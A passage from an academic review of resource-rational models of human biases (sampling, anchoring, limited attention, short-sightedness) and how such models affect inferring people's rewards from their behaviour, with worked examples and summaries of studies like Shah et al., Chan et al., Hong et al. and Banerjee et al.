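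A gamble with two equally rare prizes would help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose it offers a 1 percent chance of 1,000 dollars, a 1 percent chance of 11 dollars, and 10 dollars otherwise. Under utility-weighted sampling, the 1,000 dollars take up half of a person's thoughts and the 11 dollars less than half a percent. Under distraction, each rare prize takes up 4.2 percent. Imprecise coding of probabilities would also affect both prizes equally, since they are equally likely. An experimenter could ask people which outcomes they thought of, then vary the odds people had recently seen to distinguish distraction from imprecise coding.

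### Three meanings of "one model"

When researchers call an account unified, they may mean that the biases share a principle, an algorithm or a set of parameters.

Models share a principle when one rule, such as making the best trade between accuracy and effort, generates all of them. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, claims that models of anchoring and several availability biases are unified in this way. A shared principle helps a scientist decide which models to build, but two models generated by the same principle can assume entirely different mental operations.

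A shared algorithm means that the same operations produce several biases. This is a stronger claim, and it allows new predictions about how the biases interact. The algorithm may still need different settings for each task.

With shared parameters, a person's settings carry over from one task to another. Suppose a woman's estimates for events with a true chance of 10 percent average 17 percent. With a prior of $b = 1$, the Bayesian sampler implies she draws ten samples. If she also draws ten when she thinks about insurance, utility-weighted sampling predicts she will buy the overpriced 30-dollar policy 5 percent of the time. A neighbour whose estimates for the same events average 21 percent would draw five samples and buy the policy 19 percent of the time.

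Only this last kind of unity would let a learner measure someone on one task and predict her behaviour on another. Without it, the learner has to estimate the settings separately for each task, from the same choices it is trying to interpret.

### Attempts at a shared algorithm

Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, made the broadest attempt. Suppose 24 dots appear briefly on a screen. In their model, a person thinks of possible numbers of dots one after another, and each number tends to be close to the previous one, which is what "autocorrelated" means. She can use these numbers to answer several kinds of question:

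- Her estimate is the last number she thought of.
- Her probability that there were more than 25 dots is the share of her numbers above 25, corrected with a prior.
- To choose between "more" and "fewer" than 25, she keeps thinking until one answer leads by a set margin. The time she takes depends on how many numbers she needs.
- Her confidence in the choice is the share of numbers that support it, again corrected with a prior.

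With a margin of two and a uniform prior, someone whose first two numbers agree will be 75 percent confident, while someone who needs 100 numbers to reach that margin will be only 51 percent confident. The model therefore explains why people are less sure of decisions that took them longer, a pattern the four separate accounts don't address.

The model also explains why a comparison number can push estimates away as well as pull them closer. In an experiment with displays of about 21 to 30 dots, people who first compared the number of dots with 75.5 gave estimates too close to 75.5. After a comparison with 25.5, their estimates moved away from it. The model assumes that people start from the comparison number and reuse their thoughts from the comparison when they estimate. Starting from a distant number produces anchoring. When the number is nearby, people stop only when their thoughts clearly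 favour one side, so the estimate ends up too far on that side. The original anchoring model can't produce this shift away from a nearby number.

Zhu and colleagues list 22 effects that their model reproduces, including anchoring and the conjunction fallacy, but they didn't simulate all of them. The model inherits the conjunction fallacy from the earlier Bayesian sampler. They also expect it to inherit the effects of naming likely or unlikely examples, though this would need further assumptions about the hypotheses people consider.

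They also removed one component of the model at a time. Without the prior, the model no longer produces six effects, including the conjunction fallacy, but it still produces anchoring. With independent samples instead of a chain, it no longer produces seven, including anchoring, but it still produces the conjunction fallacy. So the two biases have different causes even within this one algorithm, and someone could be very prone to one but hardly prone to the other.

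One benefit of a common chain is that it could make sample counts comparable. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimate of 230 steps seems to clash with the evidence for very few samples, but successive steps in a chain repeat much of the same information. If each step has a correlation of $\rho$ with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, $n$ steps are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

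independent samples. For $\rho = 0.95$, 230 steps are worth about six. The catch is that $\rho$ is another unknown, and it probably differs between questions.

The model already has quite a few unknowns: the strength of the prior, the number of samples for a judgment, the margin for a choice, the speed of sampling, and the settings of the chain. Zhu and colleagues kept these values consistent across their simulations, except for a higher margin where experimenters had stressed accuracy over speed. They compared the direction and shape of the effects with people's behaviour, but not the exact sizes. Fitting the model to individuals is difficult because there is no formula for the probability of a given answer, and standard methods assume that answers on successive trials are independent. The most important open question for a reward learner is whether the data can determine all the parameters,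 which Zhu and colleagues say must be established before using the model to measure people.

The model is also only partly resource-rational. Zhu and colleagues use a simple stopping rule for choices because the optimal one is too hard to compute, and assume a fixed number of samples for probability judgments because they see no clear alternative. They leave open how the mind should divide its effort between the parts of the algorithm. None of the 22 effects concerns choices between gambles, so the model doesn't yet cover risk aversion or the weight people give to extreme outcomes.

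Nobandegani and colleagues do cover such choices. Their sampling rule needs only one parameter, the expected number of samples, though their simulations borrow others from prospect theory. The fourfold patterns hardly depend on the expected number of samples, so a learner couldn't infer it from these choices.

Bruckner, Nassar and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in Learning Across the Lifespan Emerge via Resource-Rational Computations*, derive a smaller set of biases from one quantity, the effort of sampling. In their tasks, people revise a prediction as new outcomes arrive. The model revises the prediction by sampling and stops when it is accurate enough. If a person starts from her own last prediction and stops early, she may leave it unchanged (perseveration). If she starts from a number that someone else supplied, stopping early produces anchoring. A person for whom sampling takes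 more effort should show more of both biases.

Children and older adults did show more of both than younger adults. The evidence comes from two studies across the lifespan, with 129 and 90 participants, and one of 94 younger adults. The match between the model and the data is again qualitative. Perseveration can also have another cause. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) distinguishes biases that come from saving effort from biases that come from wrong assumptions about the world. Someone who believes that a bakery never changes its pastry chef will put one bad croissant down to chance and hardly revise her opinion of the bakery. She looks like someone who stopped thinking early, but more thought wouldn't change her mind.

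A person could also use many algorithms and still be predictable if one rule determined when she used each. Lieder proposes that people learn from experience how well each of their heuristics performs and learn to select the one with the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. The weight a person gives to effort would then carry over between tasks. To predict her behaviour, a learner would also have to know which heuristics she has and what she has learned about them.

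### Whether the same people show the same biases

The same age groups were more biased in both tasks, which is encouraging for shared parameters. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* applied the idea of choosing between heuristics to gambles and found a different result. It measured a strategy's effort by the number of mental operations it takes. Older adults used different strategies, but theirs averaged 15.38 operations, against 15.26 for younger adults, and the data favoured "not simpler" over "simpler" by a factor of about six. If ageing simply made people use less mental effort, their strategies for gambles should have become simpler too.

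Comparing age groups gives only indirect evidence about what happens within individuals. To study that directly, researchers have to give the same people several tasks. Some of the studies in earlier sections did so, and found stronger correlations between tasks that were more alike. The correlation was 0.68 between Oprea's lotteries and mirrors, which looked almost identical, but only 0.30 between the noise in Frydman and Jin's gambling task and the noise in their number task.

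The relationships are weaker still across quite different biases. In *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (2015), Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov tested students on seven biases, including anchoring, base-rate neglect and overconfidence. The correlations between the biases were mostly low, and no general susceptibility to bias accounted for the results. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey and colleagues found something similar for risk, using 39 measures with about 1,500 people. People's answers to different questionnaires about risk-taking agreed fairly well, but their behaviour in one risky task was a poor predictor of their behaviour in another.

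Measurement error is part of the problem. If only half of the variation in each of two sets of scores reflects lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. The true correlation between gambling and number classification may therefore be higher than the measured 0.30.

Bias scores also mix a person's effort with their knowledge. In the anchoring model, two people who make the same number of adjustments will end up at different distances from the anchor if one knows more about the quantity. Even if each person used the same number of samples in every task, the correlation between anchoring on the height of Everest and overinsuring a house could be close to zero. A proper test would measure knowledge separately, estimate the sample count or noise level in each task, and correlate those estimates across tasks. *The samplr package* provides sampling algorithms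 and models for judgments, choices, response times and confidence, so researchers can simulate the same algorithm in different tasks. But the test requires parameters that can be recovered from the amount of data one person can provide.

Low correlations therefore don't rule out a common algorithm, but they mean that a learner can't treat someone's anchoring score as a measure of how biased her other choices will be.

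### Biases as weights on old and new information

Other unifying theories describe what biases have in common without deriving it from an optimum. In Kopp (2026), in *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty*, the common factor is the balance between prior beliefs and new evidence. If both are written as log odds, Bayes' rule simply adds them. Kopp replaces the sum with a weighted average:

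$$\text{belief afterwards} = \gamma \times \text{prior belief} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{evidence}$$

A $\gamma$ above one half gives the prior too much influence, and Kopp places anchoring and confirmation bias here. A $\gamma$ below one half gives vivid evidence too much influence, as in base-rate neglect and availability. The weight depends on how noticeable each source is, how much effort it takes to use, how reliable it has been and how uncertain the environment is. Kopp regards these weights as adaptive and the theory as compatible with resource rationality. The theory is a rival mainly because it derives the weights from a competition between the two sources rather than by calculating the best trade-off.

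The formula averages the log odds from the prior and the evidence, whereas Bayes' rule adds them. In the cancer screening question from the Nairobi experiment, the correct answer is 7.8 percent, but equal weights give 22 percent and ignoring the prior gives 89 percent. A $\gamma$ of about 0.68 happens to give the right answer, although Kopp's scheme would class it as relying too much on the prior. When the prior and the evidence favour the same conclusion, no weight gives the right answer. Someone who is 80 percent sure, and then sees evidence that favours the same conclusion by four to one, should become 94 percent sure, but the formula leaves her at 80 percent whatever $\gamma$ is. Kopp acknowledges that equal weights are only approximately Bayesian, but in these examples the gap is large.

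The general idea of weights does fit three of the four resource-rational accounts, in which estimates stay too close to one half, the usual amount or the anchor. With values from the earlier examples, the pull is about equally strong in all three, but it responds differently when effort doubles:

| Account | Pull now | Pull after doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampler, from 10 to 20 samples | 17% | 9% |
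| Imprecise coding, with the variance of the noise halved | 20% | 11% |
| Anchoring in the toy case, from 16 to 32 steps | 19% | 3% |

Someone who knew only that a person's weight was a little under 20 percent couldn't predict which of these changes would follow. Describing biases as weights is a useful summary, but the predictions come from whatever sets the weights. Kopp offers a prediction of this kind, that noticeable evidence should at first get extra weight in an informative environment and later lose it as people learn what is reliable, while in a noisy environment its influence should persist or grow.

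In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) use beliefs instead of weights. They argue that many biases arise when people hold a basic belief, such as "I am good" or "my experience is a reasonable reference", and then process information in ways that confirm it. For example, someone who takes her own experience as a reference will overestimate how many people share her opinions. This reduces a long list of biases to a few beliefs and the tendency to confirm them. Most of the biases concern how people judge themselves and others, and the account gives no numbers for choices between gambles. Someone designing a reward learner could use it to anticipate that people's reports about themselves may be flattering, but not to decide how large a correction to make.

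### Learning the model from data

A modeller can also skip the derivation and use a computer to find the pattern that best predicts behaviour. Peterson and colleagues (2021) did this for risky choice in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than in earlier studies, and trained neural networks constrained to follow the structure of various theories. With this much data, less constrained networks predicted choices better than the classic theories. The best models let the way people value a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, and the researchers could approximate this with a mixture of two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities.

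The networks' accuracy provides a ceiling against which to compare a derived theory, because it shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. But the networks learned what share of people chose each gamble, so they can predict that 70 percent of people will take a bet without identifying which people will.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a learned model of behaviour. The researchers built it by further training Llama, a large language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. For people whose data it had not seen, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or parts of the task's structure.

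Centaur comes closer than the other models to shared parameters in one respect. It uses a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one, so it can adapt to that person without anyone specifying a parameter. But those choices come from the same experiment, and predicting someone's tenth bet from the first nine is easier than predicting her bets from her estimates of a river's length.

Critics doubt that Centaur uses the task the way people do. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) report that a model can keep much of the accuracy without a task description by relying on patterns in the person's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to give one particular response. A person would obey, but in several tasks Centaur still predicted the original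 participants' choices well.

People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last response, and a good model should include them. The criticism matters when the situation changes. If the stakes rise or the time limit falls, a model that relies on earlier choices needs new ones before it can predict behavior, while a model of why people stop thinking can predict it immediately. The derived models have this advantage only if their predictions about stakes and time are right, and experiments on both have given mixed results.

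## Reward inference with assumed, learned and derived human models

Good predictions don't establish what a person wants, so researchers who compare human models also check the inferred reward. They mostly use simulated people, whose true rewards they chose. Chan and colleagues explain that nobody can look up a real person's reward, and that asking people about their values requires assumptions about how biases affect the answers.

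### Writing in temptation and false beliefs

In an early comparison from 2016, Evans and colleagues simulated a walker in a grid town who chose donuts twice and the vegetarian café once. Adding hyperbolic discounting to the human model reversed the inferred preference. This reversal depends on how the model represents temptation.

Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut gives 10 units and then −6, while the café gives 4 and then 6. The café is better overall, with a total of 10 units against 4. The walker discounts a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+d)$ and starts four steps from the donut shop and six from the café. After discounting, the café is worth 1.3 and the donut 1.0, so she sets out for the café. But if her route passes the donut shop, when she is one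 step from its door the donut is worth 3.0 and the café 2.2, so she goes in.

Evans and colleagues call a walker "naive" if she doesn't foresee that passing the donut shop will tempt her. A "sophisticated" walker foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The walker took such a detour on the one outing that ended at the café. Someone who prefers donuts would have no reason to do this, and someone who isn't tempted by them would have taken the short route. The main alternative explanation is that her choices were noisy. The probability of 0.59 that Evans and colleagues gave to a preference for the café therefore depends on the learner's prior over noise, and it rises if that prior makes high noise less likely.

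The walker may also have false beliefs. If a noodle shop further along the detour is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café. Evans and colleagues inferred rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise together. Under their model, false beliefs and ordinary preferences explained this walk better than temptation did. Temptation explains the walk only if the café's reward falls in a narrow range, high enough to be worth a detour but too low to make her resist the donuts.

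Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the three outings, 27 (54 percent) thought the walker preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to tell us much about what most people would infer. Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove an inference right, and the researchers themselves call for a better standard.

### Learning the bias together with the reward

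Assuming the wrong bias can make reward inference worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

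Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They described a person as a planner, a function that takes a map and a reward and returns actions, and trained a neural network to imitate it. The learner can then adjust the planner to fit known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit a known planner. If it has to find both with no further assumptions, it can't succeed, because some planner fits any reward. They therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and added one of two further assumptions:

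- **Some rewards are known.** The learner first fits the planner to tasks whose rewards it knows, then uses that planner to infer the rewards in other tasks.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The learner starts with a network that imitates perfect planning, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The experiments tested both methods on 12 simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. The six basic types were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method included the rewards for 7,000 of them.

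The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred reward. The table shows the average of the published scores.

| Human model | People without noise | Noisy people | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect, network planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann, network planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
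| Learned together with the rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumed perfect, exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner did better than assuming either standard model, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network outweighs the gain. For the perfect planner, exact calculation scored 98.1 percent and the method with known rewards scored 86.9 percent.

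The table supports this conclusion only for people who make no random errors. When people did make random errors, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones, because it assumed there were none. An exact planner that assumed the right amount of random error might have beaten both, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

The table also shows that learning the bias gave no average advantage for people without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square has revealed where it is, so the learner can go straight there, however odd the person's route was. Many biases that change the route but not the destination therefore don't affect the score.

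A further test shows that choosing a model by its predictive accuracy, even in new mazes, can favor one that has learned almost nothing about the reward. One version dropped the starting assumption that people are close to optimal and learned the planner and rewards together from scratch. It recovered only 2.6 percent of the possible reward. In mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted the perfect planner's moves 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version with the starting assumption. It also predicted better for all five biased planners without noise.

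Both methods also need a person's bias to be the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. People's biases on different tasks have low correlations, which suggests that this concern is justified.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows exactly how the person is irrational.

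Under the Boltzmann model, a learner can infer how much more someone values A than B from how often they mistakenly choose B. With $\beta = 1$, the person chooses A 73 percent of the time if the difference is one unit and 95 percent if it is three. A perfect chooser would take A every time in both cases, so the learner couldn't infer the size of the difference.

Short-sightedness can help in a similar way. In one of their grids, a perfect planner always walks around a hole to a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth one unit or nothing. A planner that looks only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so its choice reveals that reward's value.

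Chan and colleagues tested the biases in their catalog on 20 random decision problems, each with 64 candidate rewards. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the true reward after watching up to 30 actions. If the learner saw enough actions, every bias except loss aversion made the person easier to learn from than a perfect planner at one or more strengths. A fairly strong optimism bias was the most informative. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

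The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards. A single drive removed half of the learner's uncertainty on average when the simulated driver planned three steps ahead, but less than 1 percent when she planned seven, because she then merged between the same two cars under all four rewards.

This advantage matters mainly when the learner has to act in a new situation, where the best actions under two rewards may differ. In the original situation, a learner that confuses two rewards will still choose the right actions if a perfect planner acts identically under both. In the driving simulation, rewards inferred from the seven-step driver still earned 86 percent of the possible return, compared with 94 percent for those inferred from the three-step driver.

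The benefit also requires a precise model of the bias. For instance, a learner that assumes a Boltzmann chooser will take a short-sighted person's failure to pursue a distant reward as evidence that the reward isn't much larger than the nearby one. Chan and colleagues found that a learner can often avoid most of this harm by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and steep discounting, was also better than assuming a Boltzmann chooser. This is encouraging for derived models, because the theory may identify the kind of bias well before anyone has measured its strength.

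### How errors in the human model carry over into the reward

Models of human behavior will always be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a person can in the worst case behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a reward far from the inferred one. Suppose the learner sees a driver turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees. She might be someone who has a strong habit of choosing that exact angle, but only if her reward is unusual. The habit covers such a narrow range of angles that it hardly changes her overall behaviour, yet it completely changes the reward this one observation implies. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic,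 because the proof places the habit at exactly the angle the learner happened to observe.

Under two further conditions, they prove a more hopeful result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations $s$ the person encounters. If the model of behaviour improves, the upper bound on the reward error falls in proportion.

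The constant $c$ reflects how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ picks A 50 percent of the time, but an error in the human model leads the learner to read this as 53 percent. The inferred difference in value is then off by 0.12 units. If the true figure is 95 percent and the learner reads it as 98, the inferred difference is off by 0.95. The same three-point error therefore distorts the inferred difference about eight times as much when the person nearly always makes the same choice.

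The first condition is that only one reward fits the data best, which sets aside the problem of several rewards explaining the same behaviour. The second is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that many simulated biases fit their result, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

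The sophisticated walker in the donut example breaks the second condition too. Suppose the detour to the café takes seven steps instead of six. If both of the café's rewards are less than 86 percent of the earlier figures, she takes the short route and eats a donut. Between 86 and 136 percent, she takes the detour. Above 136 percent, she takes the short route again, because she can now walk past the donuts. The short route becomes less likely and then more likely as the café becomes more attractive, so the proof doesn't cover one of the best-known models of temptation.

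Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on how far a person's behaviour can depart from the model when she has wrong beliefs about what her actions will lead to. With five actions, rewards of at most one unit and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 100,000 times the largest error in her beliefs. Their simulations are better evidence that small errors in the model do little harm. In grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who had wrong beliefs, a short-sighted discount factor or training that was stopped early. The error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the simulated behaviour was close to the model's.

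Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as its human model came closer to people's behaviour. However, they used a network that imitated the pooled landings as the "true" person, and created the better models by blending this network with a nearly perfect pilot. Every improvement therefore moved the model directly towards the "true" person. Replacing one theory of bias with another isn't guaranteed to bring a model closer to how people behave, as the maze predictions of Shah and colleagues illustrate.

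### Deriving a person's errors from limited attention

The studies so far assumed a bias or learned one. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with value-guided construal, a resource-rational account that Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022. A construal is a simplified picture of a situation, with some objects left out. People plan well within this picture but can make mistakes because of what it omits.

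The value of a construal $C$ in situation $s$ is

$$\text{value}(s, C) = V(s, \pi_C) - |C|$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the best plan for a world that contains only the objects in $C$, $V(s, \pi_C)$ is that plan's average reward in the real situation, with all its objects, and $|C|$ is the number of objects the person attends to. An object is therefore worth attending to only if it raises the plan's average reward by at least one unit.

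Banerjee and colleagues use the example of a driver who wants to pass the car ahead, with another car in the passing lane and a third parked at the roadside. The numbers here are invented.

| The driver attends to | Value of the plan | Objects | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| The car ahead and the car in the passing lane | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| All three cars | 80 | 3 | 77 |

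The parked car doesn't change the best plan, so a resource-rational driver ignores it, but she has to consider the car in the passing lane because she might hit it.

People's attention also depends on habit and on what stands out. A driver from North Dakota may watch for ice everywhere, while one from southern California may overlook it. Banerjee and colleagues add this through weights on types of object, and assume that the driver picks a construal at random according to

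$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\text{value}(s, C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(s, C)\Big)$$

For example, $\phi_i$ could count the patches of ice in the construal, and $\lambda_i$ would then be the weight of the driver's bias towards attending to ice. With all weights at zero, and considering only the three construals in the table, the driver attends to the two relevant cars 73 percent of the time and to all three cars 27 percent of the time. If her weight for parked cars is 5, she attends to all three cars 98 percent of the time.

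This is the same exponential rule as in the Boltzmann model, but it applies to the choice of what to notice. The driver picks one construal at the start and follows the best plan for it throughout the drive, so her mistakes are consistent. If she has overlooked the ice, she won't steer around it at one moment and drive onto it the next.

The learner observes the driver's actions but not her construal. To evaluate a set of weights, it multiplies, for each possible construal, the probability that she would pick it by the probability that she would then drive as she did, and adds up the results. It then searches for the weights that make the observed drives most probable. Banerjee and colleagues call this attention-aware inverse planning.

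### How well the learner recovers the weights

The first test of the method used a grid world where reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive, and hitting a cone loses 10. Ice has no penalty but makes the car slip sideways 40 percent of the time. A driver with a moderate bias to ignore ice crosses a patch where slipping does little harm but avoids one beside parked cars. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks a crash.

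Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 drives, five in each of 25 layouts. The learner recovered the weights for ice and cones well over a range of values, but often got the weight for parked cars wrong.

In the passing example, suppose the driver has a bias of −10 against noticing the car in the passing lane. That lowers the value of the second construal from 78 to 68, still far above 39, so she notices the car practically every time. For a driver with a bias of −30, the value is 48, and she still notices the car more than 99.9 percent of the time. The two drivers behave almost the same, so a learner could hardly tell their weights apart from this scene, however much data it had. A learner can estimate a bias only from situations where it changes what the person does, and a sensible person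 overrides her biases when a mistake would be disastrous.

This hardly matters for predicting behaviour in similar scenes. It would matter if the learner had to predict rare cases in which a bias of −30 has consequences and a bias of −10 doesn't, and those cases could be the dangerous ones.

The second test ran ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a detailed driving simulator. A trained driving program controlled the simulated driver's car, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. To simulate a driver who overlooks a vehicle, the researchers removed that vehicle from the program's input, so they did not have to train a new program for each construal.

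The biases here depended on how far another vehicle was from the driver's line of travel, how its direction compared with the driver's, and whether it was approaching. The learner reliably recovered the weights on all three factors for 215 simulated drivers. It needed 80 nine-second drives per driver, or 12 minutes of driving.

However, to limit the computation, Banerjee and colleagues considered only construals that contain a single other vehicle. Every construal then has the same number of objects, so the term $|C|$ has no effect on which one the driver picks. The driving scenes show that the inference can handle realistic traffic, but they don't test the resource-rational part of the model, which is the trade-off between making a better plan and attending to fewer objects.

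### Why a different reward couldn't reproduce the behaviour

Standard inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to infer rewards from actions, assumes that people see the whole situation, so it explains odd behaviour by an odd reward. A suitable reward might predict the driver's behaviour well even if it is wrong about her reasons. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a case where such predictions fail.

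They simulated 100 drives by a driver whose reward weights were −10 for ice and 10 for cones, in a layout with two ice patches between cones. They then gave the standard method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones. It could also adjust the driver's discounting and two kinds of randomness.

The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed the two patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes missed the goal. The two drivers behave differently because one who overlooks ice plans as if the road were dry, while one who enjoys ice still knows it is slippery and allows for it.

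This proves that the problem can occur but not that it is common, because the researchers chose the layout to show it. They also restricted which rewards the standard method could use. The method might have matched the drives in this layout if it could have assigned a separate bonus to each patch. But such a reward would make little sense in any other layout and would still be wrong about what the driver wants.

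### What the learner knew in advance

The biggest limitation for reward inference is that Banerjee and colleagues gave the learner the true reward. It used that reward to infer biases, but a reward learner has to infer the reward from known biases, or infer both at once. In their grid world, hitting a cone loses the driver points but doesn't affect the car, so a driver who never notices cones would drive identically to one who sees them but doesn't mind hitting them. The learner could tell the two apart only because it was given the 10-point penalty for each cone.

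The behaviour also came from the same model that the learner used to interpret it. Recovery tests like this are useful because a method that fails on its own simulated data won't work on people. But they don't show that people form construals this way, and Banerjee and colleagues describe a test on human behaviour as an important next step. They also kept each construal fixed for a whole drive, although a real driver would update hers if a child ran into the road.

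The third limitation is that the candidate biases were specified in advance. If a driver overlooks cyclists and the model has no weight for cyclists, the learner will attribute the resulting mistakes to something else. In this respect, the method resembles a catalog of biases built around a resource-rational theory. The theory predicts which objects are worth attending to, but the modeller still has to list the ways people depart from it.

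The core isn't independent of these additions either. If ice, cones and parked cars all had a weight of −4, the driver would behave exactly as if each object had to improve the plan by five units instead of one. The data therefore don't show whether she has a bias against noticing things or finds attention more tiring than the model assumes. Researchers would need to separately measure the effort of attending to an object, as with the value of time in the anchoring model.

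The theory also doesn't explain how people know which objects to ignore. Calculating a construal's value would take more effort than the construal saves. As with other resource-rational shortcuts, people could have learned from experience which kinds of object usually matter. In that case, habits like the North Dakotan's attention to ice would be part of the theory rather than a bias to add to it.

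### Inferring rewards from real people

Research that uses real behaviour still mostly assumes approximate rationality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both groups usually assume that people maximize expected reward, and they attribute the remaining variation to random influences the observer can't see. This can work well in practice. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

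A limited search found no 2026 study that infers rewards from real people with a human model derived from a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Rawat and Rust mention an earlier attempt in this direction by Hoiles and colleagues (2020), who used rational inattention to recover both the reward and the cost of information. Rational inattention is a theory from economics in which people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort.

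*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of rationality in another way. It considers a person who is still learning to act well, so that early mistakes gradually disappear. It proves that some methods can infer such a person's reward and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. It models how errors change with practice but doesn't derive them from the effort of thinking.

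*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. It inferred rewards from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model gives each person a single reward but several planners, each with a different horizon, and mixes the planners according to the situation.

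This predicted people's actions better than a standard method without a limited horizon. The model's most probable action matched the person's 65 percent of the time on the road crossing and 72 percent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 percent for the standard method. Direct imitation, which infers no reward, did better than both, with 69 percent on the road crossing and 79 percent on the highway.

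The better human model changed the inferred reward only slightly more than repeating the training did. Rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75 on the crossing and 0.86 on the highway, while rewards from two runs of the same method correlated at between 0.80 and 0.88. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods' rewards with each other and not with a known true reward, so the study doesn't show which was closer to what people wanted.

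Kim and colleagues also fitted the horizons to the data, without calculating how much a person would gain by looking further ahead or how much effort it would take. Near a vehicle, the inferred horizon became shorter for pedestrians and longer for drivers, and a resource-rational model would have to predict this difference. They suggest testing their measure by putting the same person under time pressure. If the inferred horizon shrank while the inferred reward stayed the same, this would be good evidence that the model can separate how people plan from what they want.

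## Whether a resource-rational model could replace a bias catalog

Engineers who design machines that work with people sometimes ask cognitive scientists for the best current model of human behaviour. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) say that no such model exists, and argue that resource rationality is a promising way to build one.

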